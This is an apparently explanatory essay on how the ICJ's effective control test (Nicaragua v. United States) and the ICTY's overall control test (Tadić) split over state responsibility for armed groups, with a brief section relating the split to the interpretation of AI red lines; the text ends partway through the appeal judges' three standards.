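# Effective Control and Overall Control: How International Courts Split over State Responsibility for Armed Groups, and What the Split Suggests for AI Red Lines

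## When a state answers for the acts of others, and which courts decide

State responsibility is the international law on when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. Some of its hardest cases concern armed groups. Governments often pay, arm and advise fighters who are not their own soldiers, and those fighters sometimes murder civilians. The question is then how much control the government must have had over the fighters for the murders to count as its own acts.

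Two courts in The Hague set different tests for when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, required the state to have controlled the particular operations in which the crimes took place. In 1999 the United Nations criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that control over the group as a whole was enough. The ICJ considered the tribunal's test in 2007, rejected it and kept its own.

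### How an act becomes a state's act

Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or group as the conduct of a state. The law needs this step because a state is an organisation and can act only through people. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a codification by the UN's body of legal experts, set two conditions for an internationally wrongful act. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach an obligation that binds that state. Neither damage nor an intention to harm is required unless the particular obligation requires it, as the ban on genocide requires intent.

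The easy cases involve a state's organs, which are the people and bodies that make up its official structure, including soldiers, police, judges, legislators and town councils. What they do in an official capacity is the state's act, even when they disobey orders. The Commission's commentary cites the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them. A state also cannot avoid responsibility by reorganising, because international law treats a ministry as part of the state even if it has its own legal personality and debts under domestic law.

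The law does not attribute to a state everything that its nationals, residents and companies do, although the International Law Commission observes that in theory it could. This is partly so that a state answers only for conduct that involves it as an organisation, and partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The commentary traces the point to the Tellini affair of 1923, when assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who advised that a state is responsible for such a political crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and catch the criminal.

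That advice contains a second route to responsibility, separate from attribution, in which a state breaches its own duty by failing to act. If a crowd of private citizens storms a foreign embassy, the seizure is not automatically the host state's act, but the host state is responsible for failing to protect the building or to recover it. A court can find that inaction wrongful without attributing any of the crowd's acts to the state.

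Fighters paid by a foreign government fall between soldiers and private citizens. The Commission's rule for such cases attributes private conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it, and the commentary explains that there must be a "real link" between those who acted and the machinery of the state. International law sets the criteria for attribution, and causation alone does not meet them. Even if a massacre would not have happened without rifles that a foreign ministry of defence paid for, that fact does not settle whether the massacre is attributable to the state.

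Courts must decide how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. If the threshold is very high, a government can have a militia commit crimes for it, stay out of the details and answer for almost none of them. A low threshold can make a government answer for crimes that it neither ordered nor had any practical means of stopping. Both concerns are reasonable, and much of the disagreement between the two courts comes from which one a judge finds more troubling.

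### Primary and secondary rules

Primary rules require or forbid conduct, and secondary rules are the general rules about responsibility for breaking them. The prohibition of genocide is a primary rule. Secondary rules determine whether a militia's killings count as acts of the state that supplied it and, if so, what reparation that state owes. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the Commission's project its basic structure, insisted on keeping the two kinds of rules strictly separate.

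The distinction between primary and secondary rules explains why a dispute about one Balkan war worried people who had no interest in the Balkans. States have thousands of primary rules, one for each thing they have agreed to do or not to do, but roughly speaking a single set of secondary rules applies to all of them. The Commission wrote its articles to cover all of states' international obligations, whether a state owes them to one neighbour or to the international community as a whole. An attribution test that a court adopts in a case about a massacre is therefore available in later disputes over a seized factory or a poisoned river.

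States may agree on special rules of responsibility for a particular treaty, which then apply instead of the general rules. If they have not done so, as is common, the general rules apply.

### Internal wars, international wars and grave breaches

Courts also examine a foreign state's control over an armed group to decide whether a conflict is international or internal, which is a separate question from whether the state is responsible for the group's acts.

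The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, and nearly all of their text applies to wars between states. A single short article, common to all four, covers wars inside one state. It sets a minimum of humane treatment, and later treaties and custom have added to it. Classifying a conflict means deciding whether it is international or internal, and therefore which rules apply.

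The difference matters most for what the Conventions call grave breaches, the most serious violations they list, which include wilful killing, torture and the taking of civilian hostages. States must search for people suspected of grave breaches and either try them or hand them over. Grave breaches can occur only in international conflicts and only against "protected persons", which for civilians mostly means people in the hands of a state whose nationality they do not have. Article 2 of the ICTY's Statute gave the tribunal power to try grave breaches, so a prosecutor who brought that charge had to prove that the war was international. If the prosecutor could not prove this, the grave breaches charge would fail, but a camp guard who tortured prisoners could still be convicted of torture, which is also a crime in internal wars.

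In Bosnia, it was hard to tell whether the war was civil or international. From 1992, Bosnian Serb forces fought the government of newly independent Bosnia with backing from Belgrade, the capital of what was left of Yugoslavia. Bosnians were fighting Bosnians on Bosnian soil, as in a civil war, and captor and captive often had the same nationality. But if Yugoslavia was closely enough tied to the Bosnian Serb forces, the war was between two states. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), which covered the tribunal's work, wrote that the judges had to find when forces that fight the central authorities of their own state "may be deemed to act on behalf of another state". According to the tribunal's digest of the appeal judgment, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, such a conflict is international where a foreign state has overall control of the forces.

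Classification determines which rules of war apply to the people fighting, while attribution determines whose act a particular killing was. The two can be confused because both depend on how far a foreign state controlled some fighters.

Suppose a government equips a militia and helps to plan its campaign against a neighbouring state, and one unit then burns down a village, which nobody had planned. It seems coherent to think that the two states are at war but that the burning was not the government's act. It also seems reasonable to find it odd that the militia belongs to the government when we classify the war but not when we decide who burned the village. The ICTY and the ICJ took opposite sides in this argument.

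### Four courts with no court above them

Four courts matter to the story. They differ in what they decide and in who can come before them.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides whether one state has wronged another and what reparation is due. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms. Under its Statute, only states may be parties to its cases, so it cannot hear a massacre survivor's claim or the prosecution of a general. Both states must also have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, by referring the dispute to it, through a treaty or by a standing declaration. The lack of such acceptance is enough to keep many alleged wrongs from reaching the Court.

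The ICTY was a criminal court that tried individuals and never a state. The Security Council created it in 1993, and it closed at the end of 2017. Its full name, which appears at the head of the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), limits it to persons responsible for serious violations of international humanitarian law (the laws of war) in the former Yugoslavia since 1991. None of the rulings listed in the ICTY's press release *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) ordered a government to do anything. The appeal judges affirmed one man's acquittal, dismissed some counts against three others because the convictions were cumulative, and sent the remaining sentences back for a trial chamber to reconsider.

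The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, is the permanent successor to tribunals like the ICTY. It has operated since 2002 under a treaty, the Rome Statute, and tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The treaty lists war crimes separately for international and internal conflicts, so the ICC's judges have to classify conflicts, much as the ICTY's did. It also provides that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states.

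The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, brought by individuals or by other states that are parties to the Convention. Its case law uses the phrase "effective control" in a different sense from the ICJ's, which often causes confusion. The ECtHR asks whether a state had effective control of territory abroad in order to decide whether it owed human rights duties to the people there, as in a 1996 judgment against Turkey over property in northern Cyprus. The ICJ asks whether a state had effective control of operations in order to decide whether an act was the state's. A state could meet one test without meeting the other.

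International courts have no supreme court above them to settle disagreements about the same rule, as national courts usually do. The Statute calls the ICJ the UN's principal judicial organ, but the ICJ hears no appeals from the ICTY, the ICC or the ECtHR, and they hear none from it. Article 60 makes the ICJ's judgments final. Under Article 59, a judgment binds only the parties and only in that case, so even the ICJ is free to depart from its earlier rulings. Article 63 comes closest to giving a judgment wider effect. When a case concerns the meaning of a treaty, other parties to the treaty may intervene, and the Court's reading then also binds those that do.

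The ICTY could not ask the ICJ for guidance, because the ICJ gives advisory opinions only to bodies with authority under the UN Charter to request them, and nobody had given the ICTY that authority. In 2001 an appellant before the ICTY raised the question of whether a trial should stop until the ICJ had decided the same or a related issue. The tribunal accepted that this was a matter of general importance, but its trials generally did not wait. Bosnia's case against its neighbour was pending at the ICJ from 1993 to 2007, and the ICTY convicted and acquitted people throughout that period.

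Judges still take account of each other's decisions. Article 38 of the Statute lists judicial decisions among the subsidiary means the ICJ may use to determine the law. The Court generally tries to follow its own earlier judgments, as *New Developments Regarding the Rules of Attribution?* (2008) notes, even though nothing obliges it to. A working paper by Aloupi and Kleiner includes a remark by Judge Tanaka of the ICJ that one of the Court's judgments had exercised "tremendous influence" on its later case law and on how states argued, despite Article 59. Another court that departs from an ICJ judgment will therefore normally explain why, but it doesn't have to do more than that. If the ICJ isn't persuaded, both readings of the law stand.

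### What an AI red line is

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use, meant to hold without exception and without weighing benefits against harms. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, describes them as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some red lines would bind the people who use AI, and others would cover what a system itself does, such as replicating itself without authorisation, an example given by the World Economic Forum (2025).

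The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a real example. It reports that in 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would control any decision to launch nuclear weapons. That is a political understanding, and no court is responsible for interpreting it. The campaign wants binding rules, and it expects enforcement to combine an international treaty, national regulators and an independent technical body that checks compliance.

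Each of those bodies would have to decide what the prohibition covers, just as the ICJ and the ICTY each had to decide what control means. "Human control" over a launch is at least as open to conflicting interpretations as a government's control over a militia. Unless the states that write the rule give someone final authority to interpret it, two conflicting interpretations can both persist.

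## Nicaragua v. United States (1986): the effective control test

In 1979 an uprising ended the Somoza family's dictatorship in Nicaragua, and the left-wing Sandinista movement soon dominated the new government. Members of Somoza's National Guard and civilian opponents of the Sandinistas went into exile and began to fight the government from across the border as the contras. From 1981 the United States supported them through the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and in April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ. Part of its claim was that the United States, through the contras, was killing, wounding and kidnapping Nicaraguan citizens. The effective control test comes from the court's judgment on that claim (International Court of Justice, 1986).

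The United States argued that the International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in November 1984 and then stopped taking part. The Court still had to satisfy itself that Nicaragua's claims were sound in fact and in law, with less evidence than usual. The Court noted that the United States called no witnesses and nobody cross-examined Nicaragua's, although the judges questioned them at length. It treated ministers' evidence with great reserve unless the evidence went against their own government's interests or nobody disputed it. For the inner workings of the contras, it relied on press reports, papers from the US Congress and the sworn statement of Edgar Chamorro, a former political leader of the Nicaraguan Democratic Force (FDN), one of the two main contra groups. The thin evidence matters because the Court's most important conclusions about the contras concern what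 Nicaragua had failed to prove.

### What the United States did for the contras

The Court had good evidence of the funding. According to press reports, the CIA first allocated $19.5 million, then another $19 million late in 1981. Congress capped funding at $24 million for the 1984 financial year. Military funding ended on 30 September 1984, and the following year Congress allowed $27 million for humanitarian aid only. The contras had grown from about 500 fighters in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

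According to Chamorro, the CIA offered salaries to former guardsmen and delivered assault rifles, mortars, ammunition, uniforms, boots and radios. Argentine officers paid by the CIA did the first training, and CIA staff gradually took over. The agency taught sabotage, demolition and the use of codes that the Nicaraguan army could not break. It passed on intelligence about Sandinista troop movements from intercepted calls, aircraft and satellites, and it chose or approved the FDN's leaders. Chamorro said it also gave the FDN something close to orders. At the end of 1982 it pressed for an offensive to seize and hold territory, and when that failed it told the FDN to go back into Nicaragua and keep fighting. In 1983 it told the FDN not to destroy farms and crops, but it reversed that instruction in 1984.

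The Court accepted much of this. It held that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, and that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. But it did not accept that the United States had created the contras, because small armed bands were already raiding the border before American help arrived. It also did not accept that the United States had devised all their strategy and tactics. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that new American money had come before every offensive. The Court replied that an offensive may have to wait for funds, but this does not show that whoever provides them planned it.

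In 1983 the CIA also supplied the FDN with a Spanish manual on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare. Its author, reportedly a low-level contract employee, discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians but advised fighters to "neutralize" selected judges, police and officials in front of an assembled crowd, to hire professional criminals for unspecified jobs, and to steer demonstrators into clashes that would produce martyrs. Chamorro stated that about 2,000 copies went to FDN members, after he had some of the worst pages replaced. The US House intelligence committee blamed negligence and found no intention to break the law. According to the press, CIA officials told the committee they had meant the manual to moderate the rebels' behaviour.

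### Complete dependence

Nicaragua's broadest argument was that the contras were an American force. It described them as mercenaries whom the United States had recruited, paid and commanded, and who had no real autonomy. If that was right, the United States was responsible for every crime they committed, as it would be for crimes by its own soldiers, and Nicaragua did not need to prove who had ordered each killing.

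The Court asked whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and the United States controlled them so closely, that the law should treat them as an organ of its government. The House committee had called them an independent force and had said that the only control the United States could exercise was to stop the aid. The judges thought this assessment also suggested that the United States had considerable potential control, because the contras badly needed its aid. But they found no clear evidence that it had actually exercised enough control, across all fields, to justify treating the contras as acting on its behalf.

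The contras also kept fighting after US military aid stopped in October 1984, which suggested that they were not completely dependent on the United States. The Court did think they had been completely dependent in the early years, but Nicaragua's argument still failed because the judges could not tell how far the United States had used the control that this dependence gave it. So complete dependence seems to require both that the group cannot do without the state and that the state actually uses its position to run the group. The 1986 judgment is less clear than this, because it mixes the question of whether the contras were equivalent to an organ of the United States with the question of whether they acted on its behalf. The Court separated the two clearly only when it restated its tests in Bosnia v. Serbia in 2007.

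The test is strict because meeting it greatly expands the state's responsibility. Once a court equates a militia with a state organ, the state is responsible even for acts that violate its orders, as Mexico was in the Caire case, and the court no longer has to determine who directed a particular massacre.

### Effective control

Even if the contras were not an American organ, they could still have acted for the United States on particular occasions. The Court addressed this possibility in paragraph 115 of the judgment. To establish American legal responsibility for the alleged violations, Nicaragua would in principle have to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they took place.

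The Court held that American participation in financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping the contras, "even if preponderant or decisive", was insufficient in itself to attribute their acts to the United States. The same was true of American participation in choosing their targets and planning the whole of their operation, and of general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States. The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed those acts without American control.

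Suppose CIA officers choose a garrison town as a target and supply the rifles, the radio intercepts and the plan. The contras take the town and then shoot their prisoners. American help explains the capture of the town much more than the shooting, which the contras could have done on their own initiative and even against American wishes. Under the Court's approach, Nicaragua would need evidence connecting the United States to that operation as the contras carried it out, and evidence of general American support for the war would not be enough.

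The judgment is less clear about how close the connection has to be. The Court first considered whether the United States had "directed or enforced the perpetration" of the violations themselves. Two sentences later it referred to control of the operations during which the contras allegedly committed them. A state that ran an entire raid but never mentioned prisoners would have controlled the operation without directing the murder of prisoners. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Antonio Cassese, 2007) took the stricter view that the United States must have ordered the abuses or forced the contras to carry them out. The wording about operations is somewhat easier for a claimant to satisfy, and it appears in the sentence where the Court stated its requirement.

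The Court never decided whether the contras had committed the atrocities, because it had already concluded that any such atrocities were not attributable to the United States.

### The Latino assets

The CIA also used people it called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". According to Nicaragua, they came from unidentified Latin American countries, and US military or intelligence personnel paid them and gave them direct instructions. The Court attributed their attacks to the United States.

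The Court found that the US President had authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports in late 1983 or early 1984. People paid and instructed by the agency laid the mines in or near El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino, while American agents supervised them and provided logistic support. Nicaragua counted twelve vessels destroyed or damaged, fourteen people wounded and two killed. In other attacks, the CIA provided a mother ship, the US administration supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition, and the Latino assets carried out raids that American agents had helped to plan and direct. One of these raids, on Corinto on 10 October 1983, destroyed five oil storage tanks. The Court attributed the attacks to the United States, although nobody had proved that US military personnel took a direct part.

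The Court also declined to attribute some similar attacks to the United States. Eight days before the Corinto raid, attackers hit another oil depot, at Benjamin Zeledón on the Atlantic coast. The Court did not attribute that attack because it had no evidence that US personnel or Latino assets were involved. It reached the same conclusion about an air attack on Managua's airport, which one of the contra groups had claimed. According to a press report, the group had bought the plane from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the attack. Public claims of responsibility did not prove who had carried out an attack, either. Chamorro stated that a CIA official had instructed him to announce on the radio that the FDN had mined the harbours, although it had played no part.

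The Court did not apply the phrase "effective control" to the Latino assets, and it offered no theory of why their conduct counted as American. Cassese treats them as totally dependent on the United States and operating under its planning and direction. The facts would probably satisfy any plausible test, since the United States paid these people, gave them their tasks and supervised the work. This limits what we can learn from the comparison, because the Court had one very clear case of control and one it considered unproved, and did not have to decide anything in between.

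### What the United States still answered for

The United States still lost most of the case. The International Court of Justice held that the contras were responsible for their acts and the United States for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including its dealings with the contras. The judges found, by twelve votes to three, that training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras breached the United States' duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. Arming and training them also breached the prohibition on the use of force, but funding them was not in itself a use of force.

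The United States had justified its actions as collective self-defence, mainly of El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming. The Court rejected this argument because only an armed attack could have justified force in response, and supplying arms to rebels in another state is not an armed attack on that state.

Judge Shahabuddeen of the ICTY later read the ruling on force as attributing the contras' own use of force to the United States, under a flexible version of effective control. Cassese disagrees and says the Court held the United States responsible for what its own officials did. Cassese's reading seems better, because the Court plainly separated American conduct from that of the contras.

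The manual led to a separate finding, by fourteen votes to one. The Court held that the United States had a duty not to encourage anyone fighting in Nicaragua to violate the minimum rules in the article common to the four Geneva Conventions. It held that the United States had breached this duty by distributing a manual that advised such violations, when those responsible already knew of allegations about the contras' behaviour. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented on most of the case but voted for this finding. In the same ruling, the judges found no basis for attributing any resulting violations to the United States, which means a state can be responsible for advising fighters to kill judges even if the killings are not attributed to it.

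The limits on attribution also affected the claim for compensation. Nicaragua asked for an immediate minimum award of $370.2 million. The Court declined and left the amount of compensation to a later phase, observing that Nicaragua's evidence of its losses assumed broader American responsibility than the Court had accepted. Nicaragua would have to prove what injury each unlawful American act had caused. A later Nicaraguan government withdrew the case before the Court decided how much of the contras' violence counted as injury caused by arming them.

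The judges also treated the conflict between the contras and the Nicaraguan government as internal, and placed American actions against Nicaragua under the rules for international conflicts. The distinction made no practical difference in this case, because the same minimum rules applied to both.

### Judge Ago's separate opinion

Judge Roberto Ago, whose ideas had shaped the International Law Commission's work on responsibility, was in the majority. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Ago* (1986), he agreed that the contras' crimes were not American acts, but he described the exception more narrowly than the Court had. He wrote that the conduct of people outside the state apparatus could become the state's conduct only in the rare case where its authorities had "specifically charged" them with a particular act or task. On this approach, a court looks for a specific assignment, and the state's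 general degree of control over the group hardly matters.

Ago preferred the Court's language about whether the United States had "directed or enforced" the violations and found its remarks about control less precise. He worried that readers would confuse the contras' situation with one in which a state controls another state and is responsible for its wrongs, but the Court's test still became known as the "effective control" test.

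Ago also complained of "a certain paucity of legal reasoning" and named authorities that the Court could have used, such as the Commission's draft articles, which already contained a rule on people who act on a state's behalf, and the Court's own 1980 judgment on the hostages in Tehran. Iranian militants had stormed the US embassy there in November 1979. The Court held that the initial attack was not attributable to Iran, because the militants had no official status and there was no proof that they had acted for the authorities. Official congratulations afterwards did not change this. At that stage Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy and to help the people inside. Ago thought the contras' case was similar in many ways and regretted that the Court had not shown the continuity between the two judgments.

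He agreed with the Court about the Latino assets too, although he would have liked it to explain its reasoning. He thought that they belonged, like the CIA, to public entities that domestic law empowers to exercise government authority. This is a slightly odd description of foreign saboteurs, and it suggests that even judges who agreed on the result had not settled on a reason for it.

### The missing state practice

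Later critics focused on the lack of support for the effective control test. A rule of customary international law needs a settled practice among states and a belief that the law requires that practice. Custom was especially important here because a US reservation prevented the Court from applying multilateral treaties such as the UN Charter. When the Court discussed intervention, it set out these requirements and examined how states had acted and justified their actions. It did nothing comparable for effective control. Cassese objected that the Court had cited neither state practice nor any other authority for the test. He had by then sat as a judge in Prosecutor v. Tadić, where the ICTY rejected it.

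Other criticism was about the outcome. *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law*, published the year after the judgment, faulted the Court for not holding the United States fully responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war. The Court had accepted that the United States largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the contras, and the article questioned whether operational control remained to be proved. This is partly a disagreement about evidence, so someone could accept the effective control test and still think the Court demanded too much proof.

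The authorities Ago listed give the Court some support, but a draft by legal experts and a single earlier judgment are weak evidence of what states generally accept. The Tehran judgment also concerned militants who seized an embassy in their own capital, which is quite different from a foreign state equipping and training an army of thousands.

Cassese also objected that the test would let states evade responsibility. A state answers for officials who exceed their instructions, partly because it would otherwise be very hard to prove what those instructions were. He argued that the same principle should apply when a state uses an armed group against another state, and that the United States should therefore have answered for the contras' murders even though it most likely never ordered them. The worry about evasion is serious, but in comparing the contras to officials he assumed part of what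 he needed to prove. An official's excesses count as the state's acts because the official already acts for the state, and the Court had to decide whether the contras did.

The best reply to the critics is that attribution makes a state liable for every act it covers, even those the state did not want and could not have prevented. If general support had been enough, the United States would have been responsible for every murder, rape and kidnapping that any of the roughly 12,000 contras committed during their operations. The high threshold still did not leave the United States free to support whomever it liked, because the Court held the support itself unlawful. In 2007 the Court defended its test similarly, saying that a looser one would broaden state responsibility too far. Cassese answered that this begs the question, because a broader rule would still be the law if state practice supported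 it. He seems right as a matter of legal method, since the concern about excessive liability is a good reason to want the effective control test but is not evidence that states had accepted it.

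## Prosecutor v. Tadić (1999): the overall control test

Duško Tadić owned a café in Kozarac, a mostly Muslim town in the Prijedor district of north-western Bosnia, and belonged to the Bosnian Serb nationalist party. On 24 May 1992 Bosnian Serb forces began shelling Kozarac. They took the town, drove non-Serbs out of the district and set up detention camps. German police arrested Tadić in Munich in February 1994, and his trial, the ICTY's first, opened in The Hague on 7 May 1996. The charges included persecution, murder and beatings.

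A court could have tried him for all of this without deciding anything about Yugoslavia. But the prosecution had also charged him with grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, which required an international war. Tadić and his victims were all Bosnians, so those charges could succeed only if the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The judges therefore needed a rule for deciding when an army acts for a foreign state.

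The question was difficult because the shelling of Kozarac started five days after Yugoslavia announced its army's withdrawal from Bosnia on 19 May 1992. Early that year, the Yugoslav People's Army had about 100,000 troops and more than 700 tanks in Bosnia under Belgrade's command, and the trial judges agreed that the war was international at that stage. On 15 May the UN Security Council demanded that this army stop interfering. Soldiers who came from Bosnia stayed behind with their equipment as the new Bosnian Serb army, while the rest became the Army of Yugoslavia.

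### The 1997 verdict and Judge McDonald's dissent

Two of the three trial judges, Ninian Stephen and Lal Chand Vohrah, applied a version of the ICJ's effective control test. They accepted that Belgrade still paid the Bosnian Serb army's officers, that officers with no Bosnian background had moved into equivalent posts in it, and that its offensives depended almost completely on Yugoslav supplies. They thought this gave Yugoslavia the potential to control the army. But they wanted evidence that Yugoslavia had used that potential, such as orders from Belgrade that overrode the local corps commander, and they found none. The majority treated the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies as allies, and thought Belgrade had little need for control because the two armies had the same aims and their staffs could coordinate at the highest level.

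The IWPR reported that the majority concluded the Bosnian Serb forces were not organs or agents of Yugoslavia after 19 May, and that the victims were therefore not protected persons. According to the ICTY's press release on the verdict, *Tadic Case* (1997), Tadić faced 31 charges. The judges convicted him on eleven, for persecution and beatings, acquitted him on nine murder counts for lack of evidence, and declared the other eleven inapplicable because the law on grave breaches did not cover them.

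Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, the presiding judge, disagreed only about the grave breaches. In her dissent, published with the verdict (ICTY, 1997), she called the creation of the Bosnian Serb army a "legal fiction". The army had a new name, insignia and main staff, and some troops had moved, but its weapons, commanders, suppliers, source of pay, war aims and most of its soldiers were the same. A witness had testified that Tadić told him in mid-May, before the armies split, that Kozarac would be shelled. McDonald saw no reason why Belgrade should have had to repeat its orders a few days after the supposed withdrawal to officers it still paid. She found that Yugoslavia had effective control of the operations in Prijedor, so in her view the charges succeeded even under the strict test.

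She also argued that the majority had misread the 1986 judgment. She read it as applying effective control only to particular acts by people who were not a state's agents, and as using a separate test of dependence and control to decide who was an agent. The ICJ later made much the same distinction.

The majority and McDonald drew opposite conclusions from the two armies' shared aims. The majority reasoned that Belgrade did not need control and so probably did not exercise it, while McDonald thought the shared aims let Belgrade be sure of getting its way without leaving evidence of new orders. Outsiders have difficulty telling a loyal subordinate from a like-minded ally, because the state has no reason to overrule either. A court that requires evidence of overriding orders will therefore tend to miss control when the subordinate already agrees with the state.

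### How the appeal judges came to need a control test

Both sides appealed, and five judges, including Cassese, gave judgment on 15 July 1999 (ICTY, 1999). The prosecution asked them to drop effective control and require only a "demonstrable link" between the perpetrator and a foreign state at war. It called it absurd to use the law of state responsibility to decide a question about grave breaches. The defence replied that nobody could say how strong such a link had to be, and that the test might make a state responsible for forces it did not control. The defence conceded that the Bosnian Serb army would meet the test.

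The appeal judges began with the laws of war. They held that a conflict inside one state becomes international if another state sends in troops or if some of the fighters act on that state's behalf. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, protects members of militias that "belong" to a state in the conflict, and the judges thought belonging implied some control by that state. They cited a 1969 decision by an Israeli military court in Ramallah, which held that captured members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine did not belong to any state at war with Israel because no such government accepted responsibility for them.

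None of this specified how much control a state needs over an armed group. The Red Cross commentary on the Convention even suggests that a tacit agreement between a militia and a state may be enough. The judges concluded that the laws of war contain no criteria of their own for deciding when a group is under a state's control, so they turned to the general rules on attribution.

The prosecution argued that the case was not a claim against Yugoslavia. The judges answered that a case against a state and a grave breaches case against an individual both first require deciding when someone who is not an official acts for a state. They wrote that the conditions must logically be the same whether the court is deciding if the state is liable or if the war is international. This step brought the tribunal into conflict with the ICJ because it extended a ruling on some of the charges against one man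 to state responsibility in general.

In deciding what the ICJ had required, the judges rejected McDonald's view that the 1986 judgment contained separate tests for agents and for particular acts. They read it as making a state responsible for people who were not its officials only if the state had specifically instructed them to commit the unlawful acts. This was the strictest reading of a judgment that also refers, more loosely, to control over operations, and it made the ICJ's test easier to attack.

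### The argument from the logic of state responsibility

The appeal judges reasoned from the purpose of attribution rules, which exist partly to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. They inferred that the degree of control required should depend on the circumstances, and saw no reason why it should always be high.

If a state hires one man to blow up a power station, only its instructions connect it to the explosion, so a court should look for instructions. If a state hires a private detective to guard a foreign diplomat and the detective mistreats him, the state is responsible because it gave the detective the job, even though the job was lawful. The judges thought an armed group with a chain of command and its own rules should be treated differently because its members normally do what the group does, so a state that controls the group as a whole does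 not have to instruct each fighter.

The ICTY compared a militia under a state's overall control with the state's own soldiers. In the Youmans case of 1926, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for soldiers who had joined a mob in killing Americans, despite orders to protect them. The ICTY wanted much the same rule for such a militia, so that the state would be responsible for the militia's crimes even if it had forbidden them.

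The tribunal's reasoning about organised groups explains well why a court need not trace an order to each soldier, but it is less convincing about how much control a state must have over the group's leaders. A chain of command carries orders from the group's own commanders, so it gives a foreign state control over the soldiers only if those commanders do what the state wants. A disciplined army with its own general staff may also be better able than a loose band to ignore its sponsor. A group's organisation is a good reason to examine the state's relationship with its leaders, but it does not show that a state which helps those leaders plan a campaign should answer for everything their soldiers do.

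### The precedents

The ICTY treated practice as decisive. It relied mainly on four cases to argue that courts had required specific instructions for individuals and loose groups, but less for military or paramilitary groups.

In Stephens, the commission that settled claims between the United States and Mexico held Mexico responsible for the killing of an American during a civil war. The killer belonged to an irregular auxiliary of the Mexican army and wore no uniform or insignia. The commission did not ask whether anyone had told him to shoot. The case is good evidence that a state can be responsible for irregulars without proof of an order, but the man was serving alongside Mexico's own army on Mexican territory.

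The Yeager case came out of the Iranian revolution. In February 1979 revolutionary guards forced some Americans out of their house, kept them in a Hilton hotel for three days and took their money at the airport. Iran told the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal that the guards were not authentic. The Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible anyway, because the new government knew about the guards' work and accepted it, and could not let them exercise governmental authority while denying responsibility for the results. Again, the Claims Tribunal did not look for specific instructions. But it relied partly on a separate rule, for people who do a government's work when the official authorities are absent. Guards who run customs and immigration checks for a new government are not very similar to an army that a foreign state supports in a war in a neighbouring country.

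In Loizidou v. Turkey, the 1996 case about property in northern Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had "effective overall control" there. It did not need to establish whether Turkey controlled the local authorities' policies in detail. The Tadić appeal judges acknowledged that the case was about an entity with its own administration, not armed forces in another state. Turkey's control came from the large number of its own troops in the area. The case supports the general idea that detailed control is not always necessary, but it only weakly supports a rule about militias.

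The German case, Jorgić, was much closer on its facts because it concerned the Bosnian Serb army itself. In September 1997 a court in Düsseldorf found that Bosnian Serb forces had acted on behalf of Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia had financed, organised and equipped them, and had kept paying Yugoslav officers who continued to serve in Bosnia after 19 May. The court treated the war as international without asking whether Yugoslavia had ordered the particular crimes. But this was another criminal court classifying the same war, so its decision could not show what makes a state liable for an armed group's crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision without discussing the point.

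No court in the four cases held a state liable for the crimes of a rebel army it supported abroad, which was the issue in Nicaragua. Together, the cases cast doubt on the idea that a court must always find that the state gave specific instructions, but they are much weaker evidence that overall control was already the rule.

The practice on individuals is more solid. It includes the ICJ's Tehran judgment and Short v. Iran (1987). In Short, armed revolutionaries who did not form an organised group ordered an American to leave the country. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held that Iran was not responsible, because Ayatollah Khomeini had not told anyone in his hostile speeches to expel Americans. The appeal judges also cited the case of German agents who set fire to a terminal in New York harbour in 1916 at the request of the German authorities.

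Cryer (2012), in *International criminal tribunals and the sources of law*, calls Cassese's approach as a judge "presentational positivism" and relates it to Cassese's broader, humane view of international law. The term seems to fit this part of the judgment, because the judges presented overall control as a test that courts already applied. Their argument about evasion is stronger than their evidence from the cases.

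### The three standards

The appeal judges ended with three standards for people who are not officially part of a state.

For private individuals, and for groups without a military organisation, a court must find that the state gave specific instructions to commit the act or publicly approved it afterwards. General authority over the person is not enough.

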